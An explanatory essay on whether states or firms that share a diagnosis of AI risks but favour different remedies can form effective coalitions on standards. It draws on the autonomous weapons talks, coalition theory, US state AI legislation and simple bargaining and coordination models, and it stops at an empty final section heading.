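# Can states or firms that agree on the risks of AI but not on the remedies form effective coalitions on standards?

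## What a shared diagnosis, a remedy and a standards coalition are

In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects, agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They did not agree on whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the government experts who will develop it must also recommend its legal nature, and that a binding protocol is one option.

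In much of the diplomacy around artificial intelligence, governments and companies describe a danger in similar words but want different things done about it. Between 2021 and 2023, China, the European Union and the United States each named technical standards as critical to their plans for AI, but *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry 2024) describes three different ways of producing them. Private industry leads in the United States. The EU pairs legislation with standards, some of which the European Commission requests. In China, ministries organise and supervise the companies that draft the standards. Whether governments and companies that disagree on remedies can still form effective coalitions depends on what they agree on, what they disagree about, and what counts as effective.

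### Diagnosis, remedy and coalition

A shared diagnosis is agreement that a problem exists, what causes it, and that leaving things as they are is harmful. Before the Geneva conference, a group of governmental experts had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. A government can accept all of this and still conclude that existing law is enough. It then objects to a treaty partly because it disagrees with the last part of the diagnosis.

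Something similar may be happening among the large military powers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons, so they probably see the consequences of doing nothing differently from Austria and Mexico, which proposed negotiations. Similar language is therefore weak evidence of a shared diagnosis. An actor provides better evidence if it has already spent money or given up an option because of the danger.

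A remedy is the policy instrument that an actor wants to use on the problem, such as a treaty, a law, a technical standard or a voluntary pledge. Different remedies can be compatible. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert dialogue in which one account described a chain in which public debate leads to principles, principles to regulation, regulation to standards that show how to carry it out, and standards to assurance, meaning checks that a product or organisation does what it should. On that account, an actor who wants a law and an actor who wants a standard may want adjacent steps in the chain. They conflict only if one of them wants the standard *instead of* the law.

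A coalition is a set of actors who remain independent but coordinate their positions or conduct to achieve a common result. The seven countries that jointly proposed weapons negotiations before the Geneva meeting are a coalition of states, and a fairly simple one because they wanted the same remedy. The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers of the most capable AI models explore best practices, is a coalition of firms. Members of the same organisation do not necessarily form a coalition, since a standards committee may contain two or three coalitions working against each other, as well as participants who belong to none.

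### Four ways to disagree about a remedy

States or firms can disagree about what to do in at least four ways, and a coalition that could survive one kind of disagreement may fail because of another.

Actors may want different instruments. Singapore promotes the testing of AI systems by offering free toolkits and matching companies with outside testers, without new legislation, whereas the EU has passed an AI Act. Actors may also want the same instrument but disagree about how binding it should be, as happened in Geneva. They may prefer different forums. The United States and the EU took their work on an AI code of conduct to the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, while China also pursues its standards strategy through the BRICS group and its Belt and Road partners. Or they may disagree about how strict a rule should be or how soon it should be adopted. Human Rights Watch's *Global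 Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, but the conference settled on two years of work towards an instrument of undecided status.

Negotiators can compromise on dates and thresholds because these lie on a scale. Whether a text is binding is closer to a yes-or-no question, but negotiators can start drafting and leave it for later, as the Geneva outcome shows. An argument about which forum to use often stands in for another disagreement, such as how strict the text should be. A state that wants a weak text starts with an advantage in a body where every participant holds a veto.

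Some disagreement is only apparent. Tanner and colleagues report a dialogue in which one speaker distinguished genuine divergence from the kind that appears when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. Participants on the whole attributed divergence more to language and infrastructure than to underlying goals. This is probably true in part, since two regulators who define "incident" differently will produce reporting rules that clash even if both want the same reports. But the participants likely came from governments that already cooperate, and such governments tend to find that their goals match. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which held the dialogue, has drawn its officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Shared definitions would not have settled the disagreement over a binding weapons protocol.

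### What a standard is and what it does

Croatia's national standards body, HZN, gives the main international bodies' definition of a standard: a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The European Union's standardisation regulation (2024) adds that a standard is a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", which matters a good deal for coalitions.

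World trade law also distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations, though *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that the definition is not clear enough and causes regulatory uncertainty. A voluntary standard can become binding if an agency writes it into its rules, as the US Energy Department did in 2023 with an international method for testing industrial pumps, or if a customer writes it into a contract. EU law has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard, which the Commission requests and which gives those who follow it a presumption of meeting the law. Members who accept a standard because it is voluntary may therefore be bound by it some years later.

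Standards serve three main purposes. They make products work together, as the Wi-Fi standard does for routers and phones. They set minimum safety requirements. ISO 26262, for example, prescribes how carmakers should assess the risks of electronic systems over a vehicle's life and reduce them to a tolerable level. Standards also provide a common way to measure things, so that two parties who test the same thing get comparable results. For example, a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set out to create standardised benchmarks for AI algorithms used in health care.

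The incentives behind these jobs differ. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) separates network standards, which sustain themselves once they exist, from enforced standards, which need outside pressure. In an invented example of a network standard, two firms each gain 3 if they use the same connection protocol and nothing if they use different ones. Once they share a protocol, neither can gain by leaving it, so nobody has to police the agreement. The firms may still disagree beforehand about which protocol to choose, since one of them may profit more from its own design, but each prefers either protocol to a mismatch.

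Now suppose the standard is a costly safety test. Each firm gets 3 if both run it and 2 if neither does. If only one runs it, that firm gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each firm does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both skip it and get 2 instead of 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a written standard alone does not change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping the test, or a reward of more than 1 available only to firms certified as having run it, would make running it the better choice. A shared diagnosis is therefore not sufficient for this kind of standard, even when nobody disputes the remedy.

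AI has both kinds of standard. The Model Context Protocol, which sets out how AI agents call on outside tools and what data passes between them, is a network standard, and developers have their own reasons to use it. They have less incentive to follow safety rules for research and development. Cihon argued that the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction, the harder it is to create an incentive to follow a standard on it, and that a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community. Kerry points out that mobile phone standards came before the technology and made it possible, whereas AI standards follow the technology. Companies can sell a model before any standards committee has finished its work, so they have one less reason to settle their differences.

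Measurement falls somewhere in between. Actors who want different remedies can often accept the same test for a dangerous capability, because agreeing on the test doesn't commit them to a limit on that capability. This agreement may not last, because a regulator can turn the agreed measure into a legal threshold, and participants who expect that will fight over the measure. One participant in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise warned against confusing the *interoperability* that technical systems need, which is the ability to exchange and use information, with *compatibility*, the ability of different rules to coexist, which is all that laws need. Someone who confuses the two can present a contested policy choice as a technical necessity.

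### Who writes standards

The organisations that write standards differ in who sits at the table, and so in who can be a member of a coalition there.

Some standards bodies are set up by treaty between states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, are both specialised agencies of the United Nations, although companies and academics also take part in the ITU's study groups.

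The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of about 170 national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) likewise has one national committee per country. The two set up a joint subcommittee on AI in 2018, which had issued at least 17 specifications and reports by early 2024. European standards come from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2012/1025* notes, and ETSI works on telecommunications. National bodies can be private or part of a government. The American National Standards Institute is a private non-profit, while Singapore's body is a government department that relies on industry to do the drafting. A US vote in an ISO committee may therefore reflect what American companies want rather than what the White House wants.

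Open technical communities don't have national delegations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, lets anyone take part, and people do so as individuals. The standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has individuals in some working groups and representatives of companies, agencies and universities in others.

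Companies also form consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on technical standards for authenticating media. A consortium can leave out whoever disagrees with it, which helps it move quickly but hinders anything that depends on outsiders accepting the result. ISO's *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) allows that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose but holds that they lack the disciplines and other attributes of formal international standards, a distinction in which ISO has an obvious interest. Some participants in the forum's dialogue found ISO's own processes relatively inaccessible to civil society and small organisations, while others found fast-moving private standards opaque.

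"Consensus" also means different things in different forums. In the weapons convention, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. In the international standards bodies, Cihon notes, consensus does not imply unanimity, and small changes of wording are often enough to reach it. The same actors, with the same disagreements, might therefore produce a text in a standards body but not in the weapons convention.

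### When a coalition is effective

A coalition is effective if it passes all three of the following tests. First, its members adopt a common text. Second, the coalition holds under pressure, for instance when a member's government changes or a rival offers better terms elsewhere. Third, members or outsiders do something because of the coalition that they would not have done anyway.

The first test is by far the easiest to observe but a poor guide to the third, partly because drafters can win agreement by removing the provisions that would have changed behaviour. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News made this point about the Geneva talks, where the veto meant that any deal was likely to contain only weak terms that everyone could accept. Participants in the forum's dialogue worried that harmonising AI rules could have the same result.

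A text may also describe what its supporters already do. Suppose seven of ten developers run a certain test before releasing a model, and all ten then sign a standard that requires it. Even if all ten comply, the standard has changed the conduct of at most three developers, and of none if those three were about to start testing for other reasons. Measuring the standard's effect therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. Researchers can't observe the latter directly, so they have to approximate it, for example by comparing members with similar non-members before and after the agreement.

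Even wide and expensive adoption of a standard doesn't show that it works. ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their environmental impact, is probably the most useful precedent. According to Cihon, it had spread to 171 countries by 2017, with over 360,000 certifications that year, and certification could cost a firm upwards of $100,000 per facility. Firms do not usually spend that much for show, and the standard did spread better practices to middling companies that had never marketed themselves as green. Yet Cihon concedes that it has clearly not solved larger environmental problems. Certification confirms that a firm has a management process but does not establish how much the firm pollutes.

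How well adoption measures a standard's quality depends on the standard's purpose. Kerry writes that adoption is the ultimate judge of quality, which is nearly right for Wi-Fi, because the benefit comes from other people using the same standard. A safety standard also has to reduce danger, and firms can keep signing up for years without that happening.

A weak first agreement can still lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was hoping for something similar when she said after the Geneva conference that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". That conference has passed the first test only in a limited sense, since its participants agreed on a mandate but not on any rules.

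## Whether shared beliefs or a shared instrument hold a coalition together

Political scientists disagree about what keeps a coalition together. In the best-known account, allies share beliefs about what is wrong and can differ over the details of the remedy. Other researchers have found groups whose members agree on a policy tool but disagree about its purpose. Governments that describe the danger of AI in the same way but want different remedies look like promising allies if shared beliefs hold coalitions together, but rather poor ones if a shared tool does.

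### Three tiers of belief

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. In the framework, a *policy subsystem* is everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. That includes researchers and journalists as well as officials and lobbyists. Participants form an advocacy coalition if they hold similar core beliefs about the policy and coordinate what they do.

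Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe three tiers of belief. *Deep core beliefs* are general convictions about human nature, the weight of values such as liberty and equality, and what governments and markets should do. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them. *Policy core beliefs* apply those convictions to a whole policy subsystem, and include how serious a problem is, what causes it, and how much authority government should have over it. *Secondary beliefs* are narrower, such as beliefs about the detailed rules of one programme or the causes of a problem in one locality. They change more easily because settling a narrow claim takes less evidence and fewer people.

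Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that members of a coalition would largely agree on the policy core but less on secondary matters. A shared diagnosis is part of the policy core. So if the choice of remedy is secondary, actors who share a diagnosis should be able to form a coalition first and bargain over the remedy afterwards.

Weible tested the link between beliefs and cooperation in a dispute over marine protected areas in California. He asked participants which organisations they sought to coordinate with, and their answers formed clusters that matched their policy core beliefs. Those beliefs also predicted who worked with whom better than perceptions of power did. This is decent evidence that core beliefs bring allies together, but we can't tell from a map of contacts whether people sought out others who already agreed with them or came to agree by working together. We also can't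 tell from this result whether coalitions survive disagreement over secondary matters.

One camp in that dispute fits the framework less neatly. Commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the protected areas but disagreed on a policy core belief, the cause of the problem. They still formed a single coalition, though it was split internally and its patterns of coordination differed. Their shared position on the remedy more or less held them together, even though they did not fully agree on the diagnosis. It probably helped that they only wanted to stop the protected areas. Opponents of a proposal can fight it together without agreeing on what should replace it, whereas supporters of a standard have to agree on a text.

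Beliefs may also matter less for companies. Sabatier cites research on offshore oil leasing in which self-interest counted for more among economically motivated organisations than among ideological ones. Self-interest can outweigh politicians' beliefs as well. Daniel Nohrstedt found that actors gave up some policy core beliefs for the sake of party unity and votes.

### When the remedy belongs to the core

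The hopeful conclusion depends on beliefs about remedies being secondary, and often they aren't. A belief is secondary because its scope is narrow, so a preference about instruments that covers the whole subsystem belongs to the policy core. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith call such preferences *policy core policy preferences* and set three conditions for them: they apply across the subsystem, participants care about them a great deal, and they have divided participants for some time. One example is whether to allow oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Sabatier suggests that preferences of this kind "might be the stickiest glue that binds coalitions together".

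The dispute over a binding treaty on autonomous weapons seems to meet all three conditions. The instrument's legal status affects every rule in it, and governments care enough about that status to have left it unsettled. The subject is also not new. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, says the UN began discussing these weapons in 2013.

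If so, the prediction reverses, and actors who agree about the danger but disagree about binding law would form opposing coalitions, each held together by its preferred remedy. Their shared diagnosis would do little to unite them. Such a split can also reinforce itself, because people remember defeats more than victories and tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which Sabatier calls the *devil shift*. After a few disputes, supporters of a treaty may conclude that anyone who prefers voluntary rules really wants no rules.

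Narrower agreements are still possible. Around Lake Tahoe, in the western United States, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might both agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. States or firms that disagree on remedies for AI risks could similarly agree on a common test for one dangerous capability.

It isn't always clear which tier a preference belongs to. In the conference draft *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023) class preferences about policy instruments as secondary but trace them to more general values. Someone who values market freedom in general will want climate policy to respect it, and will therefore probably prefer voluntary measures to mandatory ones. More information about the climate may not change that preference.

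A rough check is whether an actor's preferred remedy varies with the problem. A government that wants voluntary rules for every use of AI is probably expressing a belief about government. One that accepts binding law for weapons but not for hiring software is making a narrower judgement that evidence could shift. In an encouraging example from Sabatier, some conservatives who usually favour market solutions accept much more government intervention on water pollution because they recognise that markets fail there.

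AI may also be too new for the tiers of belief to have settled. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, describe subsystems in which the issue is new, no policy deals with it yet, and nobody is sure which level of government should. They expect views on instruments to shape cooperation there at least as much as core beliefs do, and think actors may cooperate across belief groups as much as within them. By their account, the few earlier studies of such subsystems could not confirm some of the framework's key assumptions and found other reasons for working together, such as a common opponent or a material interest. AI fits this description only in part, because the EU already has an AI law, though governments have no settled international forum for the issue. If Ingold and colleagues are right, disagreement over instruments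 hinders cooperation more in a young field, but actors also work with other belief groups more easily.

Organisations that share beliefs do not necessarily come to favour the same instruments over time. The 2023 draft by Ingold and colleagues includes a case on pesticides, part of the long-established field of Swiss farm policy, in which the organisations that put ecology first split into separate groups over what measures to take.

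### Coalitions that start from a tool

In a 2014 article on the spread of emissions trading, Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons described what they called an *instrument constituency*: the economists who design such schemes, the officials who run them, and the consultants and traders who make a living from them. These people develop and promote the tool, and they gain from its spread whatever problem governments use it on. In *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016), Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett distinguished these constituencies from advocacy coalitions. Members of a constituency share an attachment to the instrument and may carry it from one problem to the next.

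AI testing could easily acquire a constituency of this kind. An auditing firm, a regulator worried about biased hiring software and a laboratory worried about biological weapons could all back the same rules for accrediting testers without agreeing on which danger matters most. But they would also have reason to defend testing after evidence showed that it didn't work. Such a constituency may therefore adopt a standard and stay together while doing little to reduce harm.

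In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a simpler alliance, which he named "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep the bans in place, because legal sellers could not compete with them on Sundays. The two groups could support the same law without meeting or agreeing on anything else.

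In 2019, Idaho became the first US state to legislate on pretrial risk assessment, the software that helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff reconstruct the debate in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Supporters of the bill warned that the algorithms could introduce racial bias and that companies used trade secrecy to hide how they worked. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade organisation for bail insurers, played a central part in drafting the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail. An association of criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness.

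Idaho's legislature eventually passed the bill unanimously, but only after removing a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The bill still gave the public access to information about the tools. The bail industry's director had told legislators that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anybody solved the bias problem. An ally who benefits from a rule's existence can accept a version that does much less to achieve the rule's stated purpose.

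Unlike the governments in Geneva, the members of these alliances all wanted the same instrument. Actors who agree on the problem but not on the remedy can't copy that approach directly, though they can look for a smaller instrument that each side wants for its own reasons.

### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a theory of this move in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on a particular outcome and can cooperate by leaving the principles out of the agreement. For instance, two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one because he thinks animals have rights and the other because the species might yield future medicines.

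Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers concerned with near-term harms, such as discrimination, had come to look like rivals of those concerned with the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups keep their separate views but cooperate on selected policy projects that served both.

Leaving the reasons out of an agreement helps when the parties disagree about reasons. The delegations in Geneva share some general principles but disagree on whether to write a binding treaty, so leaving out the reasons removes nothing they are arguing about. Sunstein also noticed agreements in which people accept an abstract phrase without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases, as the drafters of constitutions do. Diplomats use deliberately vague declarations in the same way, but the question of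 what the text requires returns as soon as somebody has to apply it.

Sunstein's idea becomes useful again if negotiators focus on a more specific practice that both remedies need. A binding treaty and a voluntary code would each work better if armed forces kept records of what their autonomous systems did. One government could accept record-keeping as a step towards a treaty, while another accepted it as a substitute for one. Their agreement might not last long, and AI legislation in US states provides some evidence on this.

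### How bipartisan support for AI bills wore thin

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard back from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. The parties largely agreed about the general problem. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Of all respondents, 65% thought it was better to start regulating at that time than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

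The legislators disagreed about the instrument. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation. Among Republicans, 38% did, while 53% preferred less formal oversight and 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. These numbers are shaky because the response rate was about 2%, and legislators who answer a survey on AI may care about it more than most. Still, the survey is a clear example of agreement on the risks but not on the remedy.

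In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have accepted this as a light rule that tacitly endorsed AI in hiring, and Democrats as a first step towards something stronger. They call such an agreement a *pseudo-consensus*. It is also an incompletely theorised agreement, and it partly broke down in 2021 over a proposed amendment. Under the amendment, employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to a state department. It included no means of enforcement, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans voted against it.

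The amendment also raised the subject of race, so the instrument was not the only change. Jacobson and colleagues find that defining the problem in terms of race divided legislators too. In Idaho, support widened after the bill's sponsor shifted the emphasis from racial bias to secrecy. In Colorado, legislators debated a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI mainly as a matter of racial discrimination, and it passed on a straight party-line vote. The earlier agreement about AI's "social and ethical risks" therefore seems to have depended partly on leaving those risks unspecified.

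But a tough instrument doesn't always split the parties. In 2022 Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition tools by police and public schools, a much stronger measure than anything in the Illinois bills, and Republicans divided over it instead of uniting against it. All six academics who gave evidence supported the pause, and only two witnesses opposed it. Users of the technology were divided, and a representative of the state's police chiefs encouraged a pause, so Republicans probably had no clear business or policing interest to defend. The study covers only bills that became law, so it can't show how often a dispute over the remedy kills a bill.

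Evidence from Europe suggests a different drawback to leaving the instrument until later. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis rather than a peer-reviewed study, uses the advocacy coalition framework to compare beliefs in responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with those in the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Lake found clusters of similar views that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final law than broad claims about values or strategy. He attributes the difference to legal drafting, which favours duties that an authority can enforce, and doesn't claim to show who influenced the law. If the pattern is real, a coalition that agrees only on why AI is dangerous will have little to contribute once drafting starts.

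### Whether governments share a diagnosis at all

All of this assumes that governments share a diagnosis of AI's risks, and they may not. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) accepts that interests and values divide governments but argues that most writing neglects a more basic problem. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, while others mean superintelligent systems or ordinary machine learning. This confusion reflects a deeper disagreement about how much and how fast AI will change things. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest economic effects over decades, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, expects a rapid transformation of nearly every sector. Two governments that held these different views could sign the same statement about AI's risks and still share very little of the diagnosis.

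Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, also finds that states "disagree radically" on how important and strategic AI will be, and so differ in how much they will spend and what trade-offs they will accept. Goldberg writes that governments may agree that AI poses certain risks but perceive those risks very differently, particularly between the developed and developing worlds. These differences matter because the seriousness of a problem is a policy core belief, and on Sabatier's account, actors who differ on it shouldn't be expected to form a stable coalition.

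Some actors don't have a consistent diagnosis of their own. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes one popular story in which AI is a danger that countries should slow down and control together, and another in which it is a race the United States has to win against China. These stories imply opposite policies, yet many of the major players want to believe both. A government in that position can sincerely sign a statement about risk and still refuse any remedy that would slow its own AI development.

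There is some evidence on the other side. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) found that international bodies with very different purposes and members were arriving at equivalent priorities, such as data protection and accountability for algorithms, while disagreeing on mechanisms. They had expected rivalry between the United States and China to split these forums into incompatible approaches. The finding is close to a case of agreeing on the problem but not the remedies, though similar wording is still weak evidence of such agreement. Comparisons of national AI strategies have the same limit.

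A coalition needs a shared diagnosis of the problem it is addressing, not of AI in general. In *Governing AI*, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) noted that committees of the European Parliament held different, sometimes widely different, views of what AI was, and warned that loose definitions lead to uncertainty and expensive litigation. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, because legislators needed only a workable definition for one law and could leave questions about the nature of the technology to others.

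Disagreement about how fast AI will advance is harder to work around, but it matters more for some standards than for others. Governments don't need a common forecast to agree that employers should tell applicants when software is judging them, since employers already use such software. Forecasts matter much more for a standard meant for dangers that only far more capable systems would pose. A government that expects modest change over several decades has little reason to adopt that standard now, however well drafted. It might accept a duty that begins only when a model passes a specified capability threshold, provided it trusted the test, because it would expect the duty to impose little burden.

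## How much disagreement over remedies bargaining can bridge

Governments that agree about a danger still have to settle on a rule. A simple bargaining model gives some idea of how far apart their preferred rules can be and still allow a deal. The model is crude, but it separates how badly an actor wants an agreement from what it wants the agreement to contain.

### The rules that everyone would accept

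Imagine every possible rule on a line, in order of strictness. Zero is the status quo, with no common rule, and higher numbers are stricter rules. For AI models, the line might run from no compulsory tests, through a short test before release, to a long list of tests with outside inspectors. Each actor i has an ideal point, x_i, and likes a rule less the further it lies from that point. The actor also bears an extra cost, s_i, if the talks fail and there is no common rule at all. It accepts a rule x if

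|x − x_i| ≤ |0 − x_i| + s_i

The left side is the distance between the rule and what the actor wants. The right side is the distance between the status quo and what the actor wants, plus the extra harm from failure. The strictest rule the actor will accept is therefore 2x_i + s_i.

Suppose that three actors have ideals of 1, 5 and 8, and that a rule needs the consent of all three.

| Actor's ideal | Strictest rule it accepts if s = 0 | Strictest rule it accepts if s = 3 |
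|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 | 16 | 19 |

If failure carries no extra loss, the first actor refuses anything above 2. The other two would go much further, but they need the first, so the group's limit is also 2. If all three attach a loss of 3 to failure, the first actor's limit rises to 5, and so does the group's. A stronger shared diagnosis (a higher s in this model) has more than doubled the bargaining range without changing anyone's view of the best remedy.

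The actors still have to choose a rule from that range. All three prefer 1 to anything lower, so they disagree over the range from 1 to 5, where the first actor prefers the lowest rule and the other two prefer the highest. When s was 0, the disputed range ran only from 1 to 2. Greater alarm has made a strict agreement possible, but it has also made the disputed range four times as wide.

The limit also depends on which actors are alarmed. If only the second and third actors attach a penalty of 3 to failure, the limit stays at 2. Campaigners therefore don't raise the limit by deepening the concern of governments that already want strict rules. They would do better to increase the concern of the least ambitious government whose consent they need, and better still to persuade it to favour a stricter rule. Raising the first actor's ideal from 1 to 2 lifts the limit by 2, whereas raising s, the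 penalty it attaches to failure, by 1 lifts the limit by only 1. The exact ratio depends on the assumption that dissatisfaction grows evenly with distance, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

Having more to lose if bargaining fails doesn't always mean that a party shares the others' view of the risks. A company that sells in ten countries may badly want one testing rule instead of ten, even if it thinks the tests are pointless.

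Political scientists call the first actor in this example a veto player. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He was comparing national political systems, where a president or a chamber of parliament might hold a veto, but the idea also applies to international talks. In general, large changes become harder as veto players multiply and their preferences diverge. When preferences lie on a single line, though, the players' positions matter more than their number. A fourth actor with an ideal of 6 would change nothing in the example, but one with an ideal of 0.5 and no fear of the talks failing would bring the limit down to 1.

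According to Ganghof (2003), all such theories share a simple idea, that an actor with a veto will use it against policies that harm its interests. This is plausible, but it helps us predict a vote only if we know those interests beforehand. Otherwise we end up inferring from a government's veto that the text harmed its interests.

The decision rule determines who has a formal veto. Every party to the weapons convention has one, whereas a standards committee can usually proceed over scattered objections. But an actor can be indispensable without a vote. If a safety rule is worthless unless the largest developer follows it, the rule can be no stricter than that developer will accept, whatever the formal procedure. If the first actor in the example is dispensable, the other two can leave it out and agree on something between 5 and 8. Their rule will be stricter but have fewer followers, and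 it may not last once the members see what outsiders gain.

### Choosing between two workable standards

Actors disagree about more than strictness. Two governments may both want a common standard for how AI systems exchange data, for example, but each may prefer the one its own companies already use. In the payoff table, the governments are A and B and the standards are E and U. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

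| | B adopts E | B adopts U |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts E** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts U** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game with conflicting interests, or the "battle of the sexes". Mattli and Büthe built on it to analyse who sets international product standards. Each government would rather accept the other's preferred option, for a payoff of 2, than fail to match and get nothing. But if they have to choose at the same time, they may well fail to match.

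Suppose B insists on U with probability q. If A insists on E, it gets 4 whenever B gives way, so its average payoff is 4(1 − q). If A gives way and adopts U, it gets 2 whenever B insists, an average of 2q. A is indifferent between the two when 4(1 − q) = 2q, or q = 2/3. The game is symmetrical, so there is an equilibrium in which each government insists on its favourite two-thirds of the time. Both insist with probability 4/9 and both give way with probability 1/9, so they fail to match 5/9 of the time. Each gets 4/3 on average, which is less than the 2 it could have had by conceding in advance.

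They can avoid this by taking turns to choose, or by having one side commit publicly. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies the same game to companies that may need to make their future AI systems compatible to avoid destructive conflicts between them. If one company is clearly ahead and chooses first, the follower gains nothing by choosing differently. In a close race, each company may lock in its design before seeing the other's. Repeating the game doesn't necessarily help, since a company may accept a mismatch now in the hope that its rival gives way in the next round.

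So far a mismatch has been worth nothing. But if each government has a large home market, its companies can do good business under their own standard even if the other government never adopts it. Suppose a mismatch is now worth 3 to each government. If B adopts E, A gets 4 from E and 3 from U. If B adopts U, A gets 3 from E and 2 from U. E is better for A in both cases, and by the same reasoning U is better for B, so each keeps its own standard. In this game, the outcome changes once the mismatch payoff rises above 2, the value of accepting the other side's standard.

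This kind of fragmentation can happen even when governments agree about the risks. The United States, the EU and China each have a home market that may be large enough to make a separate standard worthwhile, at least for some AI products. Existing agreements can also break down this way, because a government that accepted a foreign standard when its own industry was small may want to leave once that industry has grown.

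If only A has a large home market, A still insists on E, and B does best to adopt E too because it gets nothing from a mismatch. The common standard is then on A's terms. Stephen Krasner argued that global communications worked in much this way. States disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no one can gain unless someone else loses, and relative power did much to determine the choice. They formed regimes, or shared sets of principles and rules, for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution by itself, but not for international radio broadcasting or observing the earth from satellites.

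The payoffs may explain this. A state can photograph its neighbour from orbit without the neighbour's help, but two states that transmit on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals. Power mattered even where regimes existed, because their rules changed as national capabilities changed.

### Why interoperability rules last longer than safety rules

As with any network standard, neither A nor B has a reason to leave E once both have adopted it, even though B would have preferred U. A breach is also easy to see because their systems stop working together.

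In the prisoner's dilemma over a costly safety test, by contrast, the firms prefer the same agreement, so they have nothing to argue about beforehand, but each gains by breaking it. Customers may not notice the breach, because a model that skipped the test can still work well when it is released.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation. Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas call for different institutions and produce agreements that differ in stability. Parties to a coordination problem need a place to meet and a procedure for choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need someone to check what they do and some consequence for cheating. Standards committees provide a meeting place and a procedure, which is probably one reason they have done better with protocols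 than with restraints.

Snidal saw coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma as complements, and many AI standards have elements of both. Choosing a common safety test resembles a coordination game, because a developer saves money by running one test that several countries accept, but cares which country's test it is. Once the test is chosen, the developer may still be tempted to run it carelessly, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

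### How the prospect of enforcement makes bargaining harder

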